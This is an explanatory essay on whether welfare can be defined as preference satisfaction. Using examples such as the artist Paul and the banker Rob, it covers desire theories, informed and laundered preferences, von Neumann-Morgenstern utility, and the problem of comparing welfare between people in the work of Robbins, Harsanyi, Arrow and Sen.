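# Whether welfare can be defined as preference satisfaction when people's values differ

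## What does it mean to define welfare as preference satisfaction?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. One leading answer, the preference-satisfaction theory, is that a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they prefer. Economists mostly work with some version of this theory, and many philosophers defend it. It works fairly well when applied to one person at a time. It runs into trouble when two people want different things out of life and we need to judge which of them is better off, or which would gain more from some change.

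Welfare is a narrower idea than goodness in general. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good *for* the painting. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, distinguishes welfare from other related ideas. Self-help books may be right that marriage, exercise and old friends make lives go better, but that is advice about what causes welfare, and it leaves open what welfare is. A person's welfare also differs from the goodness of the world. If some people deserve to be badly off, a misfortune could improve the world while making things worse for the person who suffers it. Being a good person is also different from having a good life, since wicked people sometimes prosper.

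### Three kinds of theory

Hedonism, the oldest of the standard answers, holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is. Objective list theories hold that some things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theories, which include the preference-satisfaction theory, hold that welfare is getting what one wants.

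A desire counts as satisfied when the thing desired actually happens, even if the person feels nothing. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows how this differs from pleasure. The machine gives its user a perfect illusion of, say, having written a great novel, with all the pleasure that would bring. A hedonist has to call that life as good as one in which the user really wrote the novel, whereas a desire theorist can object that the user wanted to write a novel and never did. The case isn't decisive, because some hedonists accept that the two lives are equally good and distrust the intuition against it, but it has moved a lot of people towards desire theories.

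A second argument has been more persuasive. Heathwood imagines a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow. He does carpentry for a living, plays softball after work, and likes his life. If intellectual achievement is on the objective list, he would be in one way better off studying organic chemistry for its own sake, even though he would find it hollow. That is hard to believe, and the people who love him would be unlikely to push him into it. Heathwood makes the same objection to hedonism by imagining a woman who wants to climb the tallest peaks in the world and cares little for pleasure. How well her life goes seems to depend on whether she climbs them.

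Both cases reflect subjectivism, the view that what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. In the philosopher Peter Railton's well-known 1986 version, as reported in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. The economist John Harsanyi went further with a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that the final criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

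The most serious objection is that subjectivists, who explain a thing's value by people's desire for it, have the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing. Aristotle also held that desire follows opinion. This is surely right about how wanting feels from the inside, but it doesn't answer the case of the carpenter. He doesn't think organic chemistry worth learning, and it still looks as though learning it would do him no good.

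In 1920, the economist A.C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, which he proposed to measure indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. This appealed to them partly because choices can be observed, while pleasures are private and hard to compare between people. But the preference-satisfaction theory also has difficulty comparing one person's welfare with another's.

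### From counting desires to ranking situations

According to the simplest desire theory, the more of a person's desires are satisfied, the better her life is. Greaves and Lederman (2016) show why this fails in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Someone might have a strong desire for a good job and a weak desire for a new bicycle. Getting only the job would satisfy one desire, and so would getting only the bicycle, so the theory counts the two outcomes as equally good, which is absurd. Using the percentage of desires satisfied doesn't help, because each outcome satisfies half of them.

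The theory needs to account for how strongly a person wants things, and the obvious way is to weight each satisfied desire by its strength and add them up. Derek Parfit challenged this method by imagining a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning, which the addict then satisfies. By this method, addiction would make the person's life much better. Most people would prefer not to live like that, and their preference about their whole life seems a better guide to their welfare than the sum.

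The usual repair is to rank whole situations by preference instead of adding up desires. A desire concerns one thing, whereas a preference favours one thing over another. The job-seeker prefers having the job without the bicycle to having the bicycle without the job. The first situation is therefore better for her, and we can conclude this without measuring the strength of her desires.

In *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, Sobel (1997) gives another reason to define welfare by preferences. If a subjectivist only sorts options into those a person likes, dislikes or is indifferent to, the theory can't rank two disliked options, though one may be much worse than the other. The person's preference between them provides that ranking. By using preferences, the theorist also avoids what Sobel calls the "thankless task" of finding a zero point, the level above which a thing is good for someone and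 below which it is bad.

According to the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if that person prefers it. Most defenders count only preferences about the person's own life that the person would have if consistent and well informed.

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, turn the idea into a requirement on any measure of welfare, which they call the Deference Principle. Let *a* and *a\** be two bundles of attributes (income, health, length of life and so on), let *R* be a set of preferences, and let *w(a, R)* be the welfare of someone who has both. Then

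*w(a, R)* ≥ *w(a\*, R)* exactly when *R* ranks *a* at least as high as *a\**.

Adler and Decancq defend deference by appealing to autonomy. Philippe prefers his present situation to the one a new policy would put him in. A planner who gives the second situation the higher score replaces Philippe's judgement about his own life with somebody else's. Adler and Decancq also apply the principle across people, but only when those people have the same preferences, which is why the formula has the same *R* on both sides. Deference therefore does not determine whether Philippe is better off than a neighbour who wants something quite different.

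### Putting numbers on a ranking

A preference ranking is easier to work with once it has numbers. Decision theorists usually first require the ranking to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if they rank Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, they also rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. If the list of options is finite, any ranking that meets these two conditions can be represented by an *ordinal* utility function, which simply gives higher numbers to preferred options.

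Ordinal utilities represent only the order in which a person ranks options, so their averages and the gaps between them depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with four options whose utilities are 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of the options numbered 0 and 5. If the top option is numbered 10 instead of 5, the numbers represent the same preferences equally well, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first.

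To get gaps that mean something, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought in lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Is Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff for this traveller, or barely better than Amsterdam? Offer a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket that pays out Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. Then adjust the probability until the traveller doesn't mind which they get. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and the value of the ticket is

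(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

Since Bangkok is as good as the ticket, it also gets 3/4. Going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is therefore a gain of 3/4, three times the gain of 1/4 from Bangkok to Cardiff. If the traveller had been indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have been only slightly better than Amsterdam.

This is von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility. It assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries obey certain rules of consistency will behave as if they do this. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, because each new number is four times the old one plus one. The gain from Amsterdam to Bangkok would then be 3 and the gain from Bangkok to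 Cardiff 1, so the first would still be three times the second. The traveller's preferences therefore fix the *ratio* of the gains, but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that these ratios are ratios of welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have disputed it, and John Broome and Hilary Greaves have defended it. One reason to doubt it is that a choice between a sure thing and a gamble may reflect how a person feels about risk as well as how good the prizes are for them. If the hypothesis is true, a preference-satisfaction theorist can infer from the traveller's ranking both which holiday is better for the traveller and how the traveller's gains compare in size.

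### Comparing one person with another

The discussion so far involves only one person. Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. A *level comparison* says that one person is better or worse off than another. For example, Greaves and Lederman are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. A *unit comparison* says that one person gains more from a change than another gains or loses. In their example, Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets. He loses far less by parting with the $5 than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from a net, and he donates because he believes this.

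Comparing people's gains in welfare is different from comparing their levels of welfare. A rich patient may gain more from a heart operation than a poor patient gains from an aspirin, and be better off both before and after.

Public policy needs at least one of the two kinds of welfare comparison between people, unit or level. Economists often judge policies with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a group using information about its members' welfare. A utilitarian rule adds up gains and losses, so it needs unit comparisons. A rule based on the welfare of the worst-off person needs level comparisons to identify that person. In the middle of the twentieth century most economists thought it best to avoid such comparisons altogether, and some still do. But economists can leave them out of economics without holding that Donald is talking nonsense. Greaves and Lederman take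 it as given that some comparisons are true, and conclude that a theory of welfare that recovers none of them is false. That seems fair. An account is mistaken if it implies that there is no fact of the matter about Donald and the child.

### Tastes and values

Some differences in people's preferences are much easier for a definition of welfare to accommodate than others. If Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish, they differ in *taste*, meaning that the same dish pleases them differently. This kind of difference doesn't threaten any theory of the good life. Sobel notes that even a sensible objectivist will accept that which flavour of ice cream is better for someone depends on which one they prefer.

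Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes two hedonists. One loves music and gets no pleasure from food, and the other is the opposite. They would choose different evenings out, but both think a life is good to the extent that it is pleasant. So if they knew how much pleasure each was getting, they would agree about which of them was better off.

Voorhoeve's other pair, Paul and Rob, have no such agreement. Paul would rather be a struggling artist than a successful banker. He wouldn't accept a banker's preferences along with the career, even though he would then enjoy his success, because he believes that a life devoted to art is superior. Rob is a banker committed to competition and success, and he would refuse the reverse trade just as firmly. They differ in their *values*, meaning their views about what makes a life good. If Paul is painting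 in poverty while Rob prospers at the bank, Paul will think he is better off than Rob, and Rob will disagree. Telling them more about each other's incomes or moods won't necessarily help, since they disagree about how much those things matter.

Whether a preference is a taste or a value doesn't depend on how serious its subject is. Voorhoeve also describes two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes to the same extent, so that nobody could tell them apart at the table. One would happily give up the taste for fine food in return for a taste for music, given enough good music to listen to, but the other wouldn't.

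Under the preference-satisfaction theory, Paul's ranking of outcomes settles what is better for Paul, and Rob's settles what is better for Rob. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes the difficulty of using these rankings to compare Paul's welfare with Rob's. A preference relates one person to some outcomes, but a comparison of welfare between people relates several people to outcomes, and it isn't apparent how to get from the first to the second. Rival theories don't start with this problem, because a hedonist can look for similar brain states and an objective list theorist can look for similar circumstances.

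One person's ranking can define what is better for that person. The question is whether the rankings of many people with different values can also define how well off those people are relative to one another. Economists have mostly thought that rankings alone can't do this. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) describe a broad consensus that any systematic method of comparison has to bring in normative judgements from outside the preferences, and then set out to build a method that relies on preferences alone.

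## Which of a person's preferences bear on their own welfare?

If Paul's ranking of outcomes determines what is better for Paul, it matters which of his preferences go into the ranking. The simplest view includes all of them, but Greaves and Lederman describe three standard objections to it. Some preferences, such as a preference for donating to charity, don't seem to concern the person's own welfare. Others may be circular. If someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream, no set of welfare levels can match their preferences, because ice cream would have to be both better and worse for them than cake. Still other preferences rest on mistakes. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he has to leave the house at 6, so he prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6.30. But leaving at 6 doesn't seem better for him, since he likes being at home and 6.30 would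 be early enough.

Because of these objections, most defenders restrict the theory to preferences that are self-regarding, consistent and well-informed. Few theorists object in principle to requiring consistency, but it is difficult to decide which preferences are self-regarding and how much a person must know for a preference to count as well-informed.

### Preferences about other people

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If every satisfied desire makes a person's life better, the recovery makes Parfit's life better, which is hard to believe. Much of what people want seems to have nothing to do with how well their own lives go. Philosophers call this the scope problem.

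The problem also arises with self-sacrifice. Suppose a donor gives away a huge sum, knowing exactly what they will lose, because they want to do this more than anything else. If welfare is getting what one prefers, the gift was in the donor's interest and so wasn't a sacrifice. Heathwood has argued that a theory that adds up desires can avoid this result, since the outcome the donor most prefers may still satisfy the donor's desires less overall. But Parfit's case of the daily drug was a reason not to add up desires.

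Mark Overvold, who raised the problem of self-sacrifice in 1980, proposed excluding any desire for something that could happen at a time when the person doesn't exist. Parfit's desire that the stranger recover doesn't count, because the stranger can recover whether or not Parfit is alive. But the test also excludes desires that seem to matter. When the Red Sox won the World Series, their fans got what they most wanted, and Heathwood thinks this was surely a good thing in the fans' lives, though the team could have won if those fans had never existed. The test also admits desires it should exclude. I can do my duty only while I exist, so my desire to do my duty passes the test even if doing it ruins me.

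Parfit suggests counting only a person's desires about their own life. He imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. If he simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them without his knowing, the theory implies that this isn't bad for him. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, it is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. The distinction is clear enough, but I doubt many parents would accept what it implies about the avalanche.

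Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, takes a different approach. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a *target*, the person for whose sake one has the desire. In symbols,

*D(A, x, s, t)*

means that *A* desires that *x* happen, with strength *s*, for the sake of *t*. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake, or he might want it for his own. He wants the same event in both cases, perhaps just as strongly, and yet the desires are different. Barrett's proposal is that something is good for a person to the extent that they desire it, as an end and not just as a means, for their own sake.

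This handles the donor's case well. The donor presumably wants other people to have food or medicine for those people's sakes, so getting what the donor most wants can leave the donor worse off, as common sense suggests. A donor who also wants, for their own sake, to be a generous person recovers some of the lost welfare by giving.

Parents are a harder test for Barrett's account. Barrett thinks that in close relationships we come to want good things for the other person for our own sake as well as for theirs. A parent might say to a reckless child, "please wear a helmet for me". The child's safety is then good for the parent too, which seems right. But on Barrett's account, a perfectly selfless parent, who wanted the child to be safe only for the child's sake, would be no worse off if the child died. Heathwood thinks devoted parents sometimes benefit when their altruistic desires come true,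 and if that is right, Barrett's account leaves something out. Barrett can reply that hardly any parent is so selfless, which is probably true but would be difficult to check.

A traveller could also want a stranger on a train to recover for the traveller's own sake. Barrett replies that such a desire needs an explanation. If the traveller felt they had met a kindred spirit, it no longer seems strange that the recovery benefits the traveller. Without such an explanation, the desire is bizarre, and Barrett treats it as part of a separate problem about worthless desires.

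The most obvious objection is that the account is circular. If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me, Barrett has explained welfare in terms of welfare. Barrett replies that a desire's target is a basic psychological fact, and that a person can want something for someone's sake without thinking it would raise their welfare. A parent can tell a grown child who is enjoying a life of villainy, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." I think this answers the objection. In practice, though, economists couldn't identify the relevant desires just by observing choices, because a cheque to a charity looks the same whoever's sake the donor had in mind.

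### How much should a person know?

An example in Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* illustrates the case for correcting mistaken preferences. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. His *informed preferences*, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, favour A. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require imposing anyone else's values on Ron, because he wants to get well and the facts determine which medicine will help.

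James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. Harsanyi replies that Griffin has misdescribed his informed preferences. Peter Railton's solution is to ask what Griffin's informed self would want for his actual, uninformed self, who may be better off without the caviar. But Heathwood notes that an informed self might despise the actual one and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self, but that would use the idea of welfare to define welfare.

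Greaves and Lederman mention that some theorists require idealised preferences to fit the fundamental values the person already has, while others let those values change if the person becomes better informed and more rational. This choice matters a great deal when people's values differ. It makes no difference for Ahmed and Ron, who are wrong only about trains and medicines. But suppose that Paul, the struggling artist, would come to share Rob's admiration for competition and success if he vividly imagined every career open to him. A life of painting may still be better for Paul if idealisation has to keep his present values, but working at the bank could be better if idealisation may change them, even though he now rejects everything that makes the bank attractive to Rob.

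Neither version handles disagreement well. If Paul keeps his values, he and Rob can learn all the facts and still rank their lives in opposite orders. If his values may change, the disagreement might shrink, but it is unclear why the new ranking should have authority over Paul. The philosopher Don Loeb objects that a fully informed counterpart could be so different from the actual person that the counterpart's motives hardly seem relevant to that person's good. This objection is particularly strong in Paul's case, because he has already considered having a banker's preferences and wouldn't accept them. The argument for deferring to people's preferences was that nobody else should replace their judgement about their own lives, and if Paul's values changed enough, the new Paul may seem to be somebody else.

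### Fumagalli's middle position

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) rejects both *actual* preference theories, which count whatever people happen to prefer, and *ideal* ones, which count what people would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He defends an *informed* theory, which requires accurate information and considered judgement but tolerates some ignorance and inconsistency. He does so by replying to five objections, and some of the replies are much better than others.

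The economist Robert Sugden and colleagues accuse preference theorists of imagining an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside each inconsistent person. Psychologists have found no such agent, and if its preferences are hypothetical, it is unclear what they have to do with the real person. Fumagalli replies, I think successfully, that a theorist can test preferences for accuracy and consistency without any claim about the mental process that produced them. For example, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel treat one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When the choice depends on how the options are presented, they leave the matter undecided unless they can show that one of the choices was a mistake.

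Another worry is that even if people have informed preferences, nobody can work out what they are, since an inconsistent set can be made consistent in several ways. Fumagalli answers that the inconsistencies are usually limited. In experiments by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them. If the price someone would pay for a thing depends on how the seller describes it, an economist can still find an upper and a lower limit. This is a good answer for a policy adviser, who can often manage with a range. It only partly defends the definition, because within the range we still don't know which option is better for the person, or whether there is any fact about it.

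Fumagalli's weakest reply is to the objection that preferring something doesn't *make* it good, however well informed the preference is. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson hold this view and treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. Fumagalli responds that a theory of welfare needn't list everything that contributes to a good life, that every theory faces disputed cases, and that informed preferences tend to serve people better than ignorant ones. But the last point would also hold if informed preferences were only good evidence of welfare. Fumagalli also argues that we can't tell when preferences are reliable evidence unless we already have some theory of welfare. That is a difficulty for Hausman and McPherson, but it doesn't show that we need the preference-satisfaction theory in particular.

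Critics also complain that "preference" is ambiguous. It can mean a pattern of choices, a mental attitude or a disposition. Fumagalli accepts that researchers may use different meanings for different purposes. That seems fine for building economic models, but less so for explaining what welfare is. If Paul's welfare depends on his attitudes, it doesn't start to depend on his choices alone when an economist uses "preference" to mean choices.

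The remaining objection, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is that preferences result from deliberation about more basic desires, so we should look at those desires instead. Fumagalli points out that preference theorists can distinguish basic preferences from those that depend on beliefs, and that basic desires may be too vague to settle what is better for someone. These replies show that we needn't abandon preferences yet, but desires remain a serious alternative.

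Fumagalli mostly considers one person's welfare at a time, and says that comparisons between people raise further complications. So even if all five replies worked, we still wouldn't know how to compare Paul's welfare with Rob's.

### Laundering preferences

Some unattractive preferences don't depend on ignorance or confusion. Parfit discusses a man, invented by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. He knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but would rather count grass. Parfit adds someone who most wants to cause other people as much pain as possible without anyone finding out. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences about one's own life, these could be the best lives for the people who live them.

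One response is to "launder" preferences, removing the objectionable ones before using the rest. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that if we look only at how much utility people get, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. Goodin thinks we should see whether we can launder the preferences before concluding, as many people do, that we need rights to protect the victims.

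In a 1982 essay, Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice when calculating what is best for society, even if the people who hold them are fully informed. He argued that our obligations to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. Because this is a moral rule about which satisfactions society should promote, Harsanyi can accept that a sadist benefits from undetected cruelty and still give that benefit no weight.

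A preference theorist will find it much harder to deny that the sadist benefits. The theorist could claim that nobody who vividly appreciated all the facts would want to torture people or count grass, but it isn't clear why information must have that effect. Heathwood suspects that people who make such claims are "closet objective list theorists" who decide which things are worth having and then call a desire ideal if it is for one of those things. Greaves and Lederman accordingly rule out any standard of rationality that depends on prior claims about what is good for the person. Philosophers often cite Henry Sidgwick as a source of the informed-desire theory, but he eventually rejected it. As Parfit points out, Sidgwick decided that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which allows some things to be worth desiring regardless of what anyone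 wants.

I think a preference theorist should accept that the grass-counter's life may be good for him, and that the sadist's may be too. We can still condemn the sadist morally. Excluding worthless preferences is especially unhelpful when people have different values. Rob may think painting in poverty is hardly more worthwhile than counting grass. To decide whether Paul's preference for it should count, we would need to know which lives are worthwhile, and that is what Paul and Rob disagree about.

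### Would informed people agree?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that we have reason for some confidence that the desires of fully rational people would converge. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith hadn't given an adequate reason to expect this. Smith (2024) has since said in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* that the book was wrong about what makes people's intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

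Harsanyi, who did much to promote informed preferences, thought they would differ from person to person. He believed that people share most of their basic desires, such as those for health, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishments. But they want different jobs and divide their time differently between work and family. Since correct information is the same for everybody, he concluded that any differences between people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes, which depend on innate drives, experience and social influences.

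Harsanyi gives the example of Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. We might show that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of finding a job. But if Peter has the facts right and doesn't wish to choose by intrinsic value, Harsanyi thinks we can't tell him that he has chosen wrongly on the grounds that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. Another student with the same talents and information could choose mathematics, and neither need have made a mistake.

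## Why do separate preferences give no common scale?

Suppose Paul and Rob have learned all the facts, corrected their mistakes, and still disagree about what makes a life good. Their council is deciding whether to leave an empty warehouse alone, turn it into offices, or turn it into artists' studios with a few offices on the top floor. We ask each man to choose between lotteries over the three plans, and work out his vNM utilities from his choices.

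| Plan | Paul | Rob | Sum | Rob × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Offices | 3 | 5 | 8 | 50 | 53 |
| Studios | 5 | 4 | 9 | 40 | 45 |

If we add up the original numbers, the studios win by 9 to 8. If we first multiply Rob's numbers by ten, the offices win by 53 to 45. But Rob's preferences haven't changed. On the old numbers, he is indifferent between the studios and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the offices and a 1/4 chance of the empty building, because (3/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 1) = 4. On the new numbers, (3/4 × 50) + (1/4 × 10) = 40, so he is still indifferent.

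If the council switches from offices to studios, Paul gains 2 and Rob loses 1. If we multiply Rob's numbers by *k*, he loses *k* instead. The studios then have the higher total if *k* is less than 2, and the offices do if it is more. To know which *k* is right, we would have to know whether Rob's loss is bigger than Paul's gain, which is what we wanted to use the numbers to find out.

Comparisons of welfare levels fail in a similar way. Suppose the council wants to do the best it can for whoever ends up worst off. On the original numbers, it should choose the studios, where the lower score is 4. But subtracting 3 from all of Rob's numbers doesn't change his preferences either. He then scores −2, 2 and 1, so he is worse off under every plan, and the council should choose the offices, where he scores 2.

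If one person has a Celsius thermometer and another has a Fahrenheit one, they can compare readings by putting both into the same pan of boiling water. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whom Caradonna and Raines quote, observed that for utility we don't seem to have any such "outside thing" for two people to measure.

### What Robbins denied

In the early twentieth century, many English economists defended redistribution by arguing that the more money people have, the less they value an extra pound. They concluded that a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, as long as production doesn't suffer much.

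Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, rejected the second step. It may be true that the next pound would matter less to each person if they were richer, but this compares a person only with themselves. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, since A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins added that testing their blood wouldn't settle it either, because the test wouldn't measure satisfaction.

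Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call this view hateful, but Robbins thought we couldn't show that it was false, or that our own assumption of equality was true.

This argument is mostly about evidence, but Robbins also called comparisons "conventional" and "essentially normative". Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, notes that by his preface to the second edition Robbins was calling them judgements of value. These are different objections, because a claim can be impossible to check without being a value judgement. A guess about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday is one example.

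Many people have since read Robbins as saying that comparisons are meaningless. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession of this. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects Putnam by quoting a comment Robbins published in 1938. There Robbins called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism". He wanted economists to keep assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but to admit that the assumption came from outside economics and was justified more by ethics than by science.

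Murray Rothbard thought comparisons of welfare between people were meaningless. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argued that "equal" means nothing without a unit, and that since satisfaction has no unit, even an ethical assumption that people have an equal capacity for it makes no sense. But we can judge equality without a unit. If we lay two sticks side by side, we can see that they are equally long without having any unit of length. We do need some way to compare Paul's welfare with Rob's, but that doesn't mean we need a unit first.

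Robbins's early critics thought he was asking too much of science. The economist L.M. Fraser replied in 1932 that all social relations involve uncertainties of this kind, and Ralph Souter added in 1933 that even pure mathematics rests on conventions. Harsanyi (2008) makes a related point in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If we can't use a concert ticket, we try to give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most. We will sometimes choose the wrong friend, but that doesn't make the judgement meaningless.

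That is a good answer to doubts about evidence, but it doesn't help the preference-satisfaction theory much, because Robbins was discussing satisfaction as a state of mind. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), complained that some economists used "utility" both for satisfactions and for how much people desire things. If welfare is a feeling, there may be a fact about whether Paul or Rob has more of it, even if we never discover it. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, we already have all the relevant evidence about the warehouse, because we know how both men rank every plan and every lottery over the plans. We still don't know *k*, so the definition itself is missing something.

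### A weighted sum with no weights

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seemed to rescue the practice of adding up utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the consistency rules behind vNM utility.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better for the group, obeys them too.
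3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If all three hold, there are positive weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on such that the overall ranking of outcomes follows the sum

*W(x)* = *a*₁*u*₁*(x)* + *a*₂*u*₂*(x)* + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ*(x)*,

where *u*₁*(x)* is the first person's vNM utility in outcome *x*. The overall ranking of lotteries follows the expected value of the same sum. Greaves writes the formula without weights but adds that it holds only if we choose each person's scale suitably, which comes to the same thing, since giving Rob a weight of 10 has the same effect as multiplying his numbers by 10.

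This conclusion is surprisingly strong, given that none of the conditions mentions addition. The theorem rules out leaving the building empty, but it doesn't settle whether the council should choose the studios or the offices. If Paul's weight is fixed at 1 and Rob's is *k*, every positive *k* satisfies all three conditions, including *k* = 1, which favours the studios, and *k* = 10, which favours the offices.

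We can't treat people's gains equally until we know which gains are equal. Giving everyone's utilities equal weight doesn't settle this, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. Rob's utilities of 1, 5 and 4 could just as well be written as 10, 50 and 40. A weight of 1 would look equally fair with either set of numbers, but the two sets would give opposite answers.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that the more we knew about the people concerned, the less the weights would depend on value judgements. He hoped to find the weights by imagining life in each person's position, with that person's tastes. Neither idea is part of the theorem.

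Philosophers have also questioned the conditions. Someone who cares about equality may reject the third, because a gamble can offer everyone good prospects and yet be certain to leave somebody badly off. Sen and Weymark object that vNM utility may not measure welfare at all, and Greaves points out that this objection is independent of the difficulty about comparing people. Even if Harsanyi could answer both objections, he would still have no weights for each person's utility.

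### Arrow's theorem and Sen's response

Kenneth Arrow started with even less information than Harsanyi. He assumed in 1950 that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and asked how a society could rank its options using only its members' rankings. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, lists the four conditions Arrow thought any acceptable rule should meet:

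- It must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, society must rank *x* above *y*.
- There must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- How society ranks *x* against *y* must depend only on how individuals rank *x* against *y*. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

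Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for producing a social ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Pearce thinks the problem arises before any of these conditions is imposed. He imagines choosing between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x* and one prefers *y*, so he leans towards *x*. He then learns that under *x* each of the four can choose from 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth, who has a fatal illness, will die slowly and in terror. Under *y* she will get treatment and recover. He should obviously now choose *y*, although no child's ranking has changed, because the rankings leave out how much each child stands to gain or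 lose, which matters most here. The independence condition doesn't cause this problem, since it has no effect when there are only two options.

Sen found that vNM utilities don't fix this, even though they contain more information than rankings, as long as we are free to rescale each person's numbers separately. Under independence, the rule can use only a person's numbers for *x* and *y*. By picking a new zero and a new unit, we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Rob's 4 and 5 could become 40 and 50, or 0 and 1,000. The rule can't rely on the size of the gap, so it can use only the order of the two numbers, which is the same information as Rob's ranking.

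If we can compare gains in utility between people, society can rank options by total utility. This rule works for any set of utility functions, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks *x* against *y* using only people's utilities from those two. If we can compare levels of utility instead, society can favour the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Sen and others worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows, including many that Arrow's framework had ruled out.

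These results show why we would want comparisons, but they don't supply any. Caradonna and Raines cite Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond's complaint that researchers in this literature take the comparisons as given and never explain how to interpret them.

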